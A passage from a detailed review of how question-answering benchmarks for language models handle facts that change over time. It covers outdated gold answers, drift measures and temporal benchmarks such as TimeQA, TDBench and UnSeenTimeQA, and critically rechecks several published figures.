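Both studies used questions that one good page can answer. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses 144 harder questions, whose answers change quickly and often require several pieces of evidence. GPT-5.4 scored 70.1% with search and 48.6% without, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64.6% and 34.0%. In most failures, the models had found the information they needed but were then misled by other pages that contradicted it. The paper has no matching set of evergreen questions, so the 70.1% score is evidence that these questions are hard, but not that models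 do worse on them than on evergreen ones.

Almost half of those 144 questions come from a benchmark that does permit the comparison. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 254 questions for which a search returns conflicting or useless results. OpenAI's o3, with search, correctly answered 39.2% of the questions whose answers never change, 36.9% of those whose answers change over several years, and 17.2% of those whose answers typically change within a year. GPT-4.1 showed no such pattern, scoring 17.7%, 24.3% and 17.2%. But Pham and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to select difficult questions, which would push its scores down in every group. They didn't use o3 for this, so its results are the better guide, though the fast-changing group has only 64 questions.

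The reply about search is therefore mostly right for simple facts that a current page states outright, at least with a good search tool and a recent model. It is wrong when old and new pages conflict, although newer models may have narrowed that gap too. A standard test does little to show which case applies to a given system, because a gap of 5 points changes a TriviaQA score by only a tenth of a point.

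### Whether people ask enough of these questions for it to matter

A second reply is that if people seldom ask time-sensitive questions, a test that seldom includes them gives the right average. As a statement about averages, this is correct. If a system's two accuracies are the same in the test as in use, then:

test score − accuracy in use = (p in use − p in the test) × gap

The error is zero when the test and actual use have the same share of mutable questions. NQ-Open comes close to this for a search engine, since its questions came from searches. MS MARCO's estimated share is only about two points higher, which makes an error of about 0.3 points if accuracy on mutable and other questions differs by 15 points.

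If half of the questions people ask an AI assistant have answers that can change over time, which is the low end of a rough estimate from assistant testers, NQ-Open overstates the assistant's accuracy by 5 points and TriviaQA by about 7. The exact error is uncertain, but there is no particular reason to expect a test built from quizzes to match what people ask.

One could add to this reply that most answers that can change do so slowly. By Lauriola's labels, a model with year-old knowledge is out of date on only about 9% of MS MARCO queries.

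But an average that is accurate for users as a whole can mislead many of them. If a model without search answered 90% of the older questions correctly and, like Luna, 23.3% of those whose answers have recently changed, it would average 84% over the MS MARCO mix. Someone who used it mainly to ask about recent changes, such as which club a player has just joined or who now runs a company that has just replaced its chief executive, would get a right answer about a quarter of the time.

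## When the recorded answers go out of date

Standard datasets hold too few mutable questions to test how a system copes with change, but the ones they do hold can make a good system look worse than it is. Once a fact has changed, a system that gives the current answer loses the mark, and a system that gives the old answer gets it. Jiang and colleagues call this benchmark ageing. SelfAware's gold answer of China for the most populated country is one case, and Pletenev and colleagues list twelve more from six datasets, including these:

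| Dataset | Question | Gold answer | Answer in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Which city hosts the next Winter Olympics? | Beijing | Milan |
| SQuAD | What is Africa's largest economy? | Nigeria | South Africa |
| SQuAD | How many teams play in the Greek Super League? | 18 | 14 |
| TriviaQA | Who is fifth in line to the throne? | Princess Beatrice | Prince Harry |
| MuSiQue | Who is mayor of the city where Merrill Elam was born? | Lance Bottoms | Andre Dickens |
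| HotpotQA | How many people live in the city that contains Yau Ma Tei North? | 7.2 million | 7.4 million |

The last row is a weaker case than the others because Hong Kong's population differs from the gold answer of 7.2 million by about 3%. Whether that answer now counts as wrong depends on how strict the marking is.

### Three measures of ageing

Jiang and colleagues measured ageing in TriviaQA, BoolQ, Natural Questions, TruthfulQA and SelfAware. They kept only the questions that a language model had labelled time-sensitive, meaning that their answers can change. This left 160 questions in TruthfulQA, the fewest of the five, and 798 in Natural Questions, the most.

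On 18 and 19 July 2025, they fetched a current answer to each question. A program first searched Wikipedia, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini extracted an answer from the results. This answered only 22.3% of the questions. For the rest, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B split the question into two to four smaller ones, searched Google for each, and decided whether it had found enough, with a limit of 15 searches.

They then put the questions to eight language models and had another model judge which answers stated the same fact. Each question now had three answers to compare: the gold answer g, the fetched current answer c, and the tested model's answer m. With n time-sensitive questions, the three measures are:

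Dataset Drift Score = (questions where g ≠ c) / n

Evaluation Misleading Rate = (questions where m = c but m ≠ g) / n

Temporal Alignment Gap = (questions where m = c) / n − (questions where m = g) / n

The drift score describes the dataset alone. The misleading rate is the share of questions on which a model loses a mark for being up to date. The alignment gap is the model's accuracy against current answers minus its accuracy against gold answers, so a positive gap means the dataset underrates the model. Suppose a dataset has ten time-sensitive questions, and a model answers them like this:

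| Gold answer | Model's answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Still correct | Correct | 3 |
| Still correct | Wrong | 3 |
| Outdated | The current answer | 2 |
| Outdated | The old answer | 1 |
| Outdated | Neither | 1 |

Four gold answers are outdated, so the drift score is 40%. On two questions the model gave the current answer but got no credit, so the misleading rate is 20%. The model matches the current answer on five questions and the gold answer on four, so the alignment gap is +10 points.

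The gap can hide errors, because marks wrongly lost and marks wrongly given cancel out. If the model had given the current answer to two of the four outdated questions and the old answer to the other two, the gap would be zero, even though all four marks would be wrong.

Comparing the model's answers with both the gold and current answers also limits how many gold answers can be outdated. On three of the ten questions, the model matched the gold answer or the current one but not both, so at least three gold answers must be outdated. On another three it matched both, so at most seven can be. The same reasoning applies to published results.

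### How much of a dataset is outdated

A drift score is the percentage of outdated answers among a dataset's time-sensitive questions only, so the outdated share of the whole dataset is smaller. In Natural Questions, 10.19% of questions are time-sensitive and 24.19% of those have outdated answers, which is about 2.5% of the whole dataset.

| Dataset | Published drift score | Outdated part of the whole dataset | Largest shift between two models |
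|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 37.05% | 0.8% | 0.3 points |
| Natural Questions | 24.19% | 2.5% | 1.7 points |
| SelfAware | 28.26% | 3.2% | 1.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 36.88% | 7.2% | 4.5 points |
| BoolQ | 63.78% | 8.8% | 2.4 points |

One of the paper's peer reviewers did the same multiplication and objected that ageing affects very few questions in three of the five datasets. Jiang and colleagues replied that the product is a "misleading proxy" that understates the bias, because their measures cover only the time-sensitive questions.

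The reviewer is right about whole-dataset scores. A model can lose a mark for being up to date only where the gold answer is outdated, so the product is the most any model can lose this way. But the paper is right that someone who wants to know how a model does on mutable questions should look at those questions alone, where the penalty is much larger.

The last column shows the effect on rankings. If researchers marked against the fetched answers instead, a model's score on the whole dataset would change by its alignment gap times the share of questions that are time-sensitive. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini would gain 1.3 points and Meta's Llama-3-8B would lose 0.4, so the difference between their scores would change by 1.7 points. Outdated answers could reverse the ranking of two models that score within a couple of points of each other on Natural Questions, or within four or five on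 TruthfulQA, but would hardly ever affect rankings on TriviaQA.

Other marking faults affect scores much more than outdated answers do. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, re-marked twelve systems' answers to 301 NQ-Open questions by hand. Every system scored 13 to 59 points higher than under exact match, and the top-ranked system lost first place. Most of the gain came from accepting correct answers worded differently from the recorded ones, not from changed facts.

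### Two drift scores that cannot be right

The published results for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions are odd. Its misleading rate is 24.06% and the drift score is 24.19%, so it would have had to give the current answer to more than 99% of the outdated questions. Subtracting the misleading rate from its 36.97% accuracy against current answers leaves 12.91 points for the questions whose answers had not changed, so it would have answered about 17% of those correctly.

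No ordinary model would get nearly every changed fact right but only a sixth of the unchanged ones. Zhang and Choi found that older systems did far better on stable answers than on updated ones.

By the limits from the toy example, at least 35% of the gold answers must be outdated, not 24%, because GPT-4o-mini matched only the current answer on 24.06% of the questions and only the gold answer on another 11.02%. On BoolQ, the published score of 63.78% is too high. The model matched both answers on 60.67% of the questions, so at most 39.3% of the gold answers can be outdated. BoolQ's answers are all yes or no, so even a program that chose its current answers by tossing a coin would disagree with the gold answers only about half the time.

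Both doubtful scores match, to two decimal places, the paper's figures for Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy against current answers on the same dataset. Someone probably copied the wrong figures. GPT-4o-mini's results imply a true drift of at least 35% for Natural Questions and between 30% and 39% for BoolQ. At least 3.6% of Natural Questions and between 4.1% and 5.4% of BoolQ would then be outdated. The alignment gap, in the last column of the table, is unaffected because it doesn't use the drift score.

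Jiang and colleagues take BoolQ's high score as a sign that older benchmarks have aged more, but with the repaired figures, BoolQ's score is similar to those of TriviaQA and TruthfulQA.

An independent human count also suggests that 24% is too low for Natural Questions. Zhang and Choi found that 209 of 476 answers (44%) had changed by February 2021, but they sampled table questions heavily, which may make that figure too high for the dataset as a whole.

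### Other doubts about the study

Three people checked 105 of the fetched answers and judged 89.5% of them accurate, with only moderate agreement among themselves. If a fetched answer is wrong and the gold answer is still correct, the question is wrongly counted as outdated. If this happened for a tenth of the fetched answers, TriviaQA's drift would be about 27% instead of 37%.

Another weakness may have the opposite effect and hide real changes. The prompt that asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it had found enough evidence told it to accept information that wasn't the most recent, and to reject old information only if it was more than ten years out of date and wasn't labelled as outdated. Some of the "current" answers may therefore be old.

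Jiang and colleagues single out GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B for their relatively high misleading rates, and suggest that outdated answers affect newer models more. But these two, out of the eight models tested, also extracted the fetched answers, so part of their agreement with those answers could come from making the same mistakes in both roles. It could also come from ability, since GPT-4o-mini was the strongest model in the test.

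All eight models were small and came out between July 2023 and September 2024. A current model with good search would presumably know many more of the changed facts and so lose more marks, up to the share of questions whose recorded answers are out of date. On TruthfulQA, a system that answered every question correctly in July 2025 would have scored about 93%.

### Old passages

BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and the passage is as old as the gold answer. Jiang and colleagues tested eight models with and without the passage. The alignment gap is positive when a model agrees more with the current answers than with the gold ones. Without the passage, the gap was +2.67 points for Qwen2.5-7B and +4.44 for GPT-4o-mini. With it, the gaps fell to −12.22 and −14.89, and all eight models agreed more with the gold answers.

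Without the passage, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer on about 17% of the time-sensitive questions and only the old one on 13%. With the passage, the current answers fell to an estimated 7% and the old ones rose to about 22%, assuming the model still gave one or the other on the same questions.

Jiang and colleagues treat this as the passage misleading the model. In a reading test, though, a model is supposed to answer from the passage, so the old answer is correct. The result is a problem only for researchers who use BoolQ, with its passages, to measure whether a model's statements are true today.

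The paper's published example of an outdated passage isn't a good one. BoolQ's answer to whether people have to pay for ITV Hub, a British streaming service, is yes. But the passage describes a paid version without adverts, and the paper describes the current service as free with adverts or paid without them. The two arrangements are much the same, so the gold answer seems to have been wrong from the start.

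*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) uses 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the accepted answer was reversed. In these cases, adding one outdated document to the prompt could make a model change a correct answer.

Pletenev and colleagues' accuracy figures need the same caution. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 500 questions from each dataset, marked against the original gold answers, first with no documents and then with passages containing the answer. The figures are percentages correct:

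| Dataset | Evergreen, no documents | Mutable, no documents | Evergreen, with documents | Mutable, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 39.9 | 34.4 | 66.0 | 63.5 |
| TriviaQA | 66.1 | 58.1 | 74.9 | 68.2 |
| SQuAD | 17.1 | 16.8 | 62.7 | 59.8 |
| HotpotQA | 36.7 | 28.2 | 74.6 | 72.7 |
| MuSiQue | 11.3 | 8.0 | 27.8 | 31.5 |

Without documents, the model did worse on mutable questions in all five datasets. The samples are small, with only about 30 mutable questions from TriviaQA. Pooled across the datasets, the difference is a little under 5 points, with a standard error of about 2.5.

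Pletenev and colleagues attribute the difference to mutable questions often needing newer information than the model has. That can't fully explain it when the gold answers are old, since newer information would lower the model's score. Some of the gap probably comes from correct answers being marked wrong because the dataset is out of date, but the figures don't separate these from the model's real errors. Documents help on mutable questions here partly because they are old enough to agree with the gold answers.

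### Filter, date or renew

Pletenev and colleagues prefer to remove questions whose answers can change. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) did this by hand in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* before comparing methods of marking answers. They also removed some questions whose gold answers were plainly wrong. Together, these removals left 3,020 of 3,610 NQ-Open questions and 1,938 of 2,000 TriviaQA questions.

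Filtering out the mutable questions means that models no longer lose marks for giving an updated answer, and that scores from different years stay comparable. It has little effect on the score itself. On the Natural Questions figures above, it would raise the model's score without documents by only about one point.

Filtering makes the score more accurate for the questions that remain, but it worsens the gap in coverage. If half the questions people ask an assistant are mutable and its accuracy is 15 points lower on them, its NQ-Open score overstates its accuracy in use by about 5 points before filtering and 7.5 points after.

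Filtering also removes questions whose gold answers are still correct. If between a third and a half of the mutable gold answers are outdated, at least half of the removed questions were still usable. A researcher could remove only the outdated questions, but would have to recheck the rest every year, and those left would increasingly be questions whose answers rarely change.

SimpleQA contains only evergreen questions, so its answers should stay correct, but it covers nothing that happened after 2023. Wei and colleagues required every question to be answerable as of 31 December 2023, so that the benchmark could fairly test any model trained on data up to that date.

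The second remedy is to add a date to the question, such as "as of 2018", so that an old answer stays correct permanently. This is easy when the right date is known, but nobody knows the right dates for TriviaQA. Some of its answers were already out of date when it appeared in 2017, so adding "as of 2017" to those questions would make the answers permanently wrong.

Adding a date to a question can also lower a system's accuracy. Zhang and Choi (2021) added dates to 400 questions whose answers do not change over time, and the accuracy of their retrieval-based system fell from 44.2% to 28.8%. Further training on dated questions raised it to 39.8%. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that the date in a system prompt (the instructions that come before a user's question) still affects scores on tests such as grade-school mathematics. A model-assisted check found no time-dependent questions in any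 of those tests. Researchers who state a date should therefore state the same one for every system they compare.

A third study, *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), labels 1,913 Japanese claims true or false as of the day the researchers collected the evidence. Only some of the six models tested responded to the stated date. The labels will stay valid for that date, but labelling the claims for another date would require gathering the evidence again.

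Adding a date to a question also changes what it tests. "Who is the minister as of 2018?" tests whether a model knows who was minister in 2018, and a model could answer it correctly without knowing who the minister is now.

Only renewal, which means replacing the old answers with current ones, keeps a benchmark testing present-day knowledge. Jiang and colleagues told their reviewers that fetching answers to all 798 time-sensitive Natural Questions items cost $49.53, or about six cents each, so doing it monthly would cost roughly $600 a year. At 89.5% accuracy, a renewed set would contain about 84 wrong answers, compared with at least 280 outdated ones before. People would still need to check the renewed answers, since about one in ten would be wrong.

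Programs cannot always retrieve the pages needed to check answers automatically. *Stale-Document Poisoning* reports that 48 of the 87 official medical pages it tried to save blocked its program or were unavailable. A developer can avoid old answers by generating new questions from fresh documents, as *YourBench* (2025) does, but then earlier and later scores are based on different questions.

Answers have to be updated repeatedly, and a score based on updated answers means little unless the date of those answers is given. In 2025, Pletenev and colleagues corrected the answer to the question about the next Winter Olympics from Beijing to Milan. That answer went out of date in February 2026, when the Milan Games ended and the next Games were the 2030 Games in the French Alps.

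## Benchmarks whose questions name a time

Questions that name a time mostly avoid the problem of outdated answers. They are rare in search logs, so researchers who want thousands of them have had to collect or create them.

### Collecting them from older datasets

TempQuestions (2018) has 1,271 questions about time selected from earlier datasets. Jia, Pramanik and colleagues thought that about a thousand questions were too few to train a neural network, so in *Complex Temporal Question Answering on Knowledge Graphs* (2021) they compiled TimeQuestions, which has 16,181.

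Jia and colleagues searched eight datasets of questions to be answered from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as Wikidata. They used two programs to find time expressions such as "in the year 1998" and a dictionary to find signal words such as "after" and "during". About 20,000 questions had at least one match. The researchers removed roughly a fifth of these by hand as false matches, checked the answers to the rest, replaced any wrong answers, and sorted the questions into four categories.

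| Category | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit time | "which movie did jaco van dormael direct in 2009?" | 6,521 |
| Implicit time | "who was king of france during the ninth crusade?" | 1,476 |
| The answer is a time | "what year did lakers win their first championship?" | 5,916 |
| Ordinal | "what was the first film julie andrews starred in?" | 2,946 |

The counts add up to more than 16,181 because some questions belong to two categories. Only questions in the first two categories name a time, so at most 49% of TimeQuestions is time-specified.

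The true share is lower because the time makes no difference in some questions. Jia and colleagues give the example "which oscar did leonardo dicaprio win in 2016?" He had won only one when they wrote, so a system could ignore the year. Chen and colleagues made the same complaint about TempQuestions. A few questions also have answers that can change, such as "when was the last time the orioles won the world series?", if the baseball team wins again.

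The mix of question types in TimeQuestions affects a system's total score. The systems that Jia and colleagues tested did best on questions whose answer is a time and worst on ordinal questions, where even the best system's first choice was right on fewer than half. A system can therefore score well largely by answering "when" questions.

### Writing them from dated facts

Chen and colleagues built TimeQA so that every question would meet their definition of time-sensitive, meaning that changing the time changes the answer. They started from Wikidata, which records a start date, an end date or a single point in time for many facts. From it they gathered about 150,000 facts that change over time, each with a subject, a relation and a list of periods. They dropped facts with numerical values, such as a county's population, because Wikipedia's text seldom repeats the exact figure.

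A program then looked for each value in the subject's Wikipedia article. It accepted a value if the article linked to it, contained its exact name or had similar enough wording, and otherwise marked the period unanswerable. Chen and colleagues discarded facts with more than half of their periods unanswerable and removed some facts with common relations such as "play for", which left about 5,500 facts.

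Crowdworkers checked each of these timelines against the article and corrected the errors. They revised 41.6% of the periods, so automatic matching alone would have made a poor benchmark. Sometimes Wikidata was wrong, and in other cases the article named the team but not the dates, or called the team by a different name.

TimeQA has 5,060 facts, and workers needed about five minutes for each and earned a dollar for it. The work therefore took somewhat more than 400 hours and cost about $5,000, before quality checks. GAIA, a far smaller benchmark, took about twice as long. TimeQA has more than 41,000 questions because a program can write many questions from each correct timeline.

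#### One fact, two questions

LeBron James's career shows how the last step works. His timeline begins like this:

| Period | Team |
|---|---|
| 2003–2010 | Cleveland Cavaliers |
| 2010–2014 | Miami Heat |
| 2014–2018 | Cleveland Cavaliers |

For each relation, Chen and colleagues wrote two to five templates, such as "Which team did [person] play for [time]?" A program fills in the person and a time, using "in", "between", "before" or "after".

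For the easy version, the program uses the dates at the ends of a period, as in "Which team did LeBron James play for from 2010 to 2014?" If the article contains "Miami Heat (2010–2014)", a reader can match the dates. For the hard version, the program picks a time inside the period, as in "Which team did LeBron James play for in March 2012?" The answer is still the Miami Heat, but the reader has to work out that March 2012 falls between the two dates.

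A year alone can be too coarse to determine a single answer. James changed teams in the summer of 2010, and the US had two presidents in 2017. Some periods in Wikidata also have more than one value (7% of those in TimeQA), such as when someone held two jobs at once.

About one test question in seven has no answer in the article, and a system gets the mark only if it returns nothing.

#### Scores

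Chen and colleagues tested BigBird and FiD, two systems that could read long documents and were among the best in 2021. Both received the article along with the question. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly, scored by exact match.

| System | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| BigBird, trained on Natural Questions | 28.6 | 25.5 |
| BigBird, trained on TriviaQA | 33.7 | 27.7 |
| FiD, trained on TimeQA only | 15.7 | 10.3 |
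| FiD, trained on Natural Questions, then TimeQA | 60.5 | 46.8 |
| People | 89.0 | 87.0 |

These systems scored over 60% on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, so training on ordinary questions carried over badly to questions that name a time. The hard version lowered the best system's score by 14 points and people's by only 2.

A further test suggests that the systems were often matching words. Chen and colleagues took questions that a system had answered correctly and changed the date in each one three times, always within the same period. A system that knows where James played in March 2012 should give the same answer for June 2013. Only 66% of the answers stayed the same.

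The easy and hard questions overlap in difficulty. For a third of the easy questions, the article doesn't state the date that the question gives. FiD got 49% of those right, close to its 45% on the hard development questions, and over 64% of the other easy questions.

When BigBird had to find the right Wikipedia passage before answering, its accuracy fell to about 14% on easy questions and 11% on hard ones. The search step ranked a useful passage first for fewer than 30% of questions.

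Newer models do better when given the article. *AdapTime* (2026), which presents a method for temporal reasoning, reports that GPT-4 scores 71.6% on easy questions and 54.6% on hard ones. In the same table, T5-large, a much smaller and older model, scores 59.5% on the hard questions, presumably after training on TimeQA. GPT-4's lower score than T5-large on these questions may therefore be due as much to unfamiliarity with the format as to weak reasoning.

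### Generating them from a database

*Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TDBench, a system that generates questions from a temporal database instead of handwritten templates. A temporal database is a table in which each row has a start date and an end date. One row might record that Barack Obama was president of the United States from 2009 to 2017. TDBench makes a question from such a table in three steps.

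The first step in TDBench is to choose what to ask. Database designers often declare which columns determine which others at any one moment. In a table of leaders, a country and a role determine a name, since a country has at most one president at a time. TDBench puts the country and the role in the question and uses the name as the answer.

The second step adds a condition on time. TDBench writes a query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases, and takes the condition from Allen's interval algebra, a list of the 13 possible relations between two periods. If *a* is a term in office and *b* is a period chosen at random, three of the conditions are:

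- *a* before *b*: a.end < b.start
- *a* meets *b*: a.end = b.start
- *a* contains *b*: a.start < b.start and a.end > b.end

In the third step, GPT-4o turns the query into an ordinary question, and the database runs the query to get the answer. For example, the query for the president of Brazil whose term ended exactly four months before 1 May 2019 (1 January 2019) returns Michel Temer.

TDBench can also join two tables on a shared column. Joining a table of Olympic Games to the table of leaders produces the question "Who was the president of the host country during the 1988 Summer Olympics?" The question identifies its period by an event, so a system has to find the host country and the date of the Games before it can look for the president.

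Kim and colleagues made 6,177 questions from Wikipedia data and 1,704 from tables on subjects such as carbon taxes, same-sex marriage laws and Netflix shows. An organisation could do the same with its own records, which a model is unlikely to have seen in training.

Some queries return nothing, and models sometimes answered these questions anyway. No US president's term ended exactly half a year before 20 January 2001, for example, but one model answered Bill Clinton, whose term ended on that day. When the models received rows from the database with each question, GPT-4o was correct on 67.8% of the questions with one answer and 62.4% of those with none. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, was correct on 49.9% and 7.8%. All the models did best with conditions such as "in 2025" and struggled with "contains" and "overlaps", which require checking both ends of a period.

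When GPT-4o translated the queries into questions, the questions matched their queries 91.5% of the time. About one question in twelve therefore doesn't quite fit its recorded answer, and even a perfect system could lose up to 8.5 points. Kim and colleagues grade the dates a model states in its explanation as well as its answer.

### Invented facts

A model may already know where a famous athlete played in 2012, so a correct answer on TimeQA is weak evidence that it can reason about time. Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *UnSeenTimeQA* by giving 150 easy and 150 hard TimeQA questions to GPT-4 under four conditions.

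| What GPT-4 received | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 44% | 39% |
| The question and the original text | 74% | 71% |
| The text with a made-up name in place of each answer | 52% | 56% |
| The same, with the person renamed in both text and question | 46% | 37% |

In the third condition, the text might give Lionel Messi's 2010 club as "FC Aftermath", which conflicts with what the model learned in training. In the fourth, the text replaces Messi's name with "Teo Tsiuri", so what the model learned about Messi doesn't help it answer.

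Comparing the second and fourth rows shows that replacing the names lowered scores by 28 points on the easy questions and 34 on the hard ones. Some of that loss could come from imperfect replacement, since the program changed only exact matches of a name, although Uddin and colleagues checked for inconsistencies and found few. They also take the similar scores in the first and last rows as a sign that GPT-4 relies on memory. That comparison is less useful, because the first row tests what GPT-4 remembers when it has no text to read, and the last tests how well it reads when memory can't help. The similarity is probably a coincidence.

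In *Test of Time* (2024), Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues give an example of the same effect. They gave Google's Gemini Advanced a list of Chelsea football club's head coaches with their dates and asked who came before Mauricio Pochettino. The model correctly answered Frank Lampard, who had returned for a short second spell in April 2023. When they replaced the names with E1 to E5 and asked again, the model chose E4, the coach listed just before Pochettino, and missed the second spell in E2's entry.

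The benchmark uses no real names. A program generates a random network of people or things, joins them with numbered relations, and gives each link a start and end time. A typical question is "Find the entity that evidently was the R17 of E69 in year 1932." There are 2,800 such questions, and a second part has 1,850 problems in date arithmetic, such as working out the earliest day someone can renew a driving licence.

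GPT-4 Turbo averaged 64% on the invented networks and Gemini 1.5 Pro 67%. Both models were better at saying when a relation began (89% and 93%) than at saying who held it in a given year (65% and 72%). "When" questions were also the easiest on TimeQuestions, so a benchmark with many of them will make a system look better than it is.

Scores also depended heavily on the number of facts. GPT-4 Turbo scored 40% on the densest networks, with about 620 facts each, and 92% on small Wikidata extracts of about 25 facts each, with the names removed. The order of the facts affected scores too. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 46% when the facts came in random order and 74% when Fatemi and colleagues sorted them by entity and date.

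GPT-4 can probably answer such questions without relying on memory, since it scored 92% on extracts that contain no familiar names. It most likely scored much lower on the altered TimeQA texts because finding dated facts in long prose is harder than reasoning over a tidy list of them.

UnSeenTimeQA takes its facts from an invented delivery business, in which trucks and aeroplanes move packages between cities in 25 to 33 steps. Each of its 10,800 questions asks where a package is at a certain time. Some add a complication, such as asking where it would be if one journey took 66 minutes longer. The easy version gives the start and end times of every step, the medium version gives the start time and duration, and the hard versions give only the duration.

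| Version | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93.7 | 100 |
| Medium | 92.9 | 100 |
| Hard, one step at a time | 49.8 | 93.3 |
| Hard, some steps at the same time | 42.9 | 84.4 |

The human scores come from only 15 questions per version. GPT-4o's most common mistake in the third row was leaving a step out of its sum. The benchmark tests careful bookkeeping over a long list more than understanding of time, and people would rarely ask an assistant questions like these. Its main advantage is that a program can generate new questions whenever an old set leaks into training data.

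### Changing the time in the question

Another way to learn whether a model uses the time in a question is to change how the question refers to that time. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) devised eight tests, most of which alter existing questions automatically. They ran the tests on GPT-4 and five open models, without giving the models any documents to consult. For the first four tests, the table gives the score on the changed questions as a share of the score on the original ones.

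| Test | What it involves | GPT-4 | The other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative time | "in 1954" becomes "69 years ago" | 70% | 50–72% |
| Removal | The year disappears | 53% | 51–61% |
| Year shift | The year is wrong by ten | 31% | 30–56% |
| Reversal | The question asks for the date instead | 53% | 32–45% |
| Positioning | The year moves to the front | Score up 3% | Score up 1–5% |
| Fact checking | Judge a dated claim true, false or conflicting | 36.5% right | 31–53% right |
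| Event dating | Give the exact day of a historical event | 56% right | 13–39% right |
| Event ordering | Say which of two events in the same year came first | 54% right | 36–53% right |

A sound model's accuracy should fall in the removal and year-shift tests, because the model should not give the 1954 answer when the question no longer mentions 1954. But GPT-4 still gave more than half of its correct answers after the year was removed. Either it fell back on the best-known answer, or those questions didn't depend on the year and so were not really time-specified. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, but it's a useful check on any benchmark of this kind.

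The meaning of "69 years ago" depends on when someone asks, so Wallat and colleagues first asked each model what year it was and counted back from its reply. They also counted only the questions that a model got right both with the year and with the relative phrase. That can only lower the score, since a model whose answers vary will lose some on any second attempt. When they compared the two forms directly on 1,000 new questions, GPT-4 scored 42.2% with the year and 32.3% with the relative phrase, a loss of 23% instead of the 30% found by counting only questions right in both forms. For Command R+, the loss falls from 34% to 19%.

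The year-shift results need more caution. Five of the six models score exactly the same for a shift of one year as for a shift of ten, and the sixth differs by a tenth of a point. This is very unlikely to be chance, so one set of figures probably overwrote the other. In the ordering test, four models also have identical scores for events one year and ten years apart.

The results for GPT-4 on ordering events look sounder. GPT-4 did barely better than chance on events from the same year and reached 87% accuracy on events a century apart, though it gave the correct year for 77% of events when asked directly.

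The reversal test is the best evidence that a model can recall a fact when asked one way but not when asked another. A model may correctly answer "the Nobel Prize in Physics" when asked which award Yoichiro Nambu received in 2008, then answer that he never received it when asked for the year.

### What is known about newer models

Most of these scores come from models that developers have long since replaced, and papers from 2026 still report old models on TimeQA. For example, *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), which studies whether models can learn to decline questions they can't answer, tests GPT-4o from 2024 and o4-mini from 2025. The figures above are therefore weak evidence of how hard these benchmarks are for the best models of late 2026, which may well have closed most of the gap.

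*Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a newer benchmark, tests models including GPT-5 and Claude on documents that change over time. Its results suggest that the longest-lasting difficulties are ordering events, retrieving the full timeline and handling false premises. With the relevant material in the prompt, the best score was 92% on multiple-choice questions and 67% on putting events in order. When the models relied on a search step, the best ordering score fell to 31% because the search missed parts of the timeline. No model scored above 28% on questions that contained a confident false premise.

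### Low upkeep, narrow coverage

Time-specified questions are useful mainly because their answers rarely expire. TimeQA's answers from 2021 are nearly all still right, and nobody has had to maintain them. The exceptions are questions with an open-ended time range, such as "Which team did LeBron James play for after 2018?", which would gain a second correct answer if he moved. Marking is also easy, because most answers are names of people, teams or employers, and a program can compare them with the gold answer.

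Templates produce questions worded differently from how people would ask them. Chen and colleagues had crowdworkers rewrite a sample of TimeQA's questions in natural language, and BigBird's score fell by about 6 points on both versions of the benchmark. They consider the gap narrow enough for template questions to stand in for real ones. That seems fair for the wording, though the rewritten sample also had a different mix of relations, which could explain some of the drop. GPT-4o words TDBench's questions fluently, but their content is unnatural, since few people want to know, for example, whose term ended exactly four months before 1 May 2019.

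The survey by Piryani and colleagues describes a general trade-off in which crowdworkers produce small, good-quality question sets and programs produce large, noisier ones. The smallest set in their list is FreshQA, with 600 questions, and the largest is ComplexTempQA, with 100 million questions that a program generated from Wikipedia.

Models can answer some questions from memory, which is a growing problem for benchmarks that use real facts. Uddin and colleagues asked three people to search the web for the answers to questions from TimeQA and two similar benchmarks, reading at most five articles per question. They found between 88% and 98.8% of the answers. Models train on much the same pages, and the benchmarks have been online for years. An evaluator can measure how much memory helps by also running the test without the documents, as Uddin and colleagues did, but can't remove its influence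 without inventing the facts.

Like any test with fixed answers, these benchmarks can't show whether a system knows what is true now. Zhang and Rayz (2025), in *Temporal Understanding Under Deictic Frame of Reference*, object that most such benchmarks assume a single fixed viewpoint. They removed the names from TimeQA's timelines, told four models that the current year was, for example, 1905, and asked them to rate how close an event was to the present on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings peaked at the stated year and fell for events before and after it, at least within 50 years. So the models could treat a stated year as the present, which is easier than noticing that something they learned has since changed.

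Omitting mutable questions matters because they are much more common in search logs than time-specified ones. TDBench can also make mutable questions, by selecting rows that have no end date and adding "currently" to the question. Their answers stay correct only as long as someone keeps the table up to date.

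## Benchmarks that ask for the answer on a given day

A question that names a past time can keep the same gold answer for years, but the answer to a mutable question changes, so anyone who builds a benchmark from mutable questions has to decide how to handle the changes. Some builders attach a date to each question and record the answer that was correct on that date. These answers need no upkeep, but they can't test whether a system knows about the present. Other builders leave the questions undated and keep replacing the answers or the questions themselves. This method can test current knowledge, but it takes continual work, and scores from different dates are hard to compare.

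### Several dated answers to one question

Zhang and Choi collected SituatedQA's dated answers for the questions in NQ-Open that they had identified as mutable. For each question, a crowdworker searched a February 2021 copy of Wikipedia and wrote a short timeline giving the current answer, the previous answer, and the dates on which each began and stopped being correct. Workers could leave out the previous answer or a date if they had read three articles without finding it. In the development and test sets, two workers wrote timelines for each question and another checked them.

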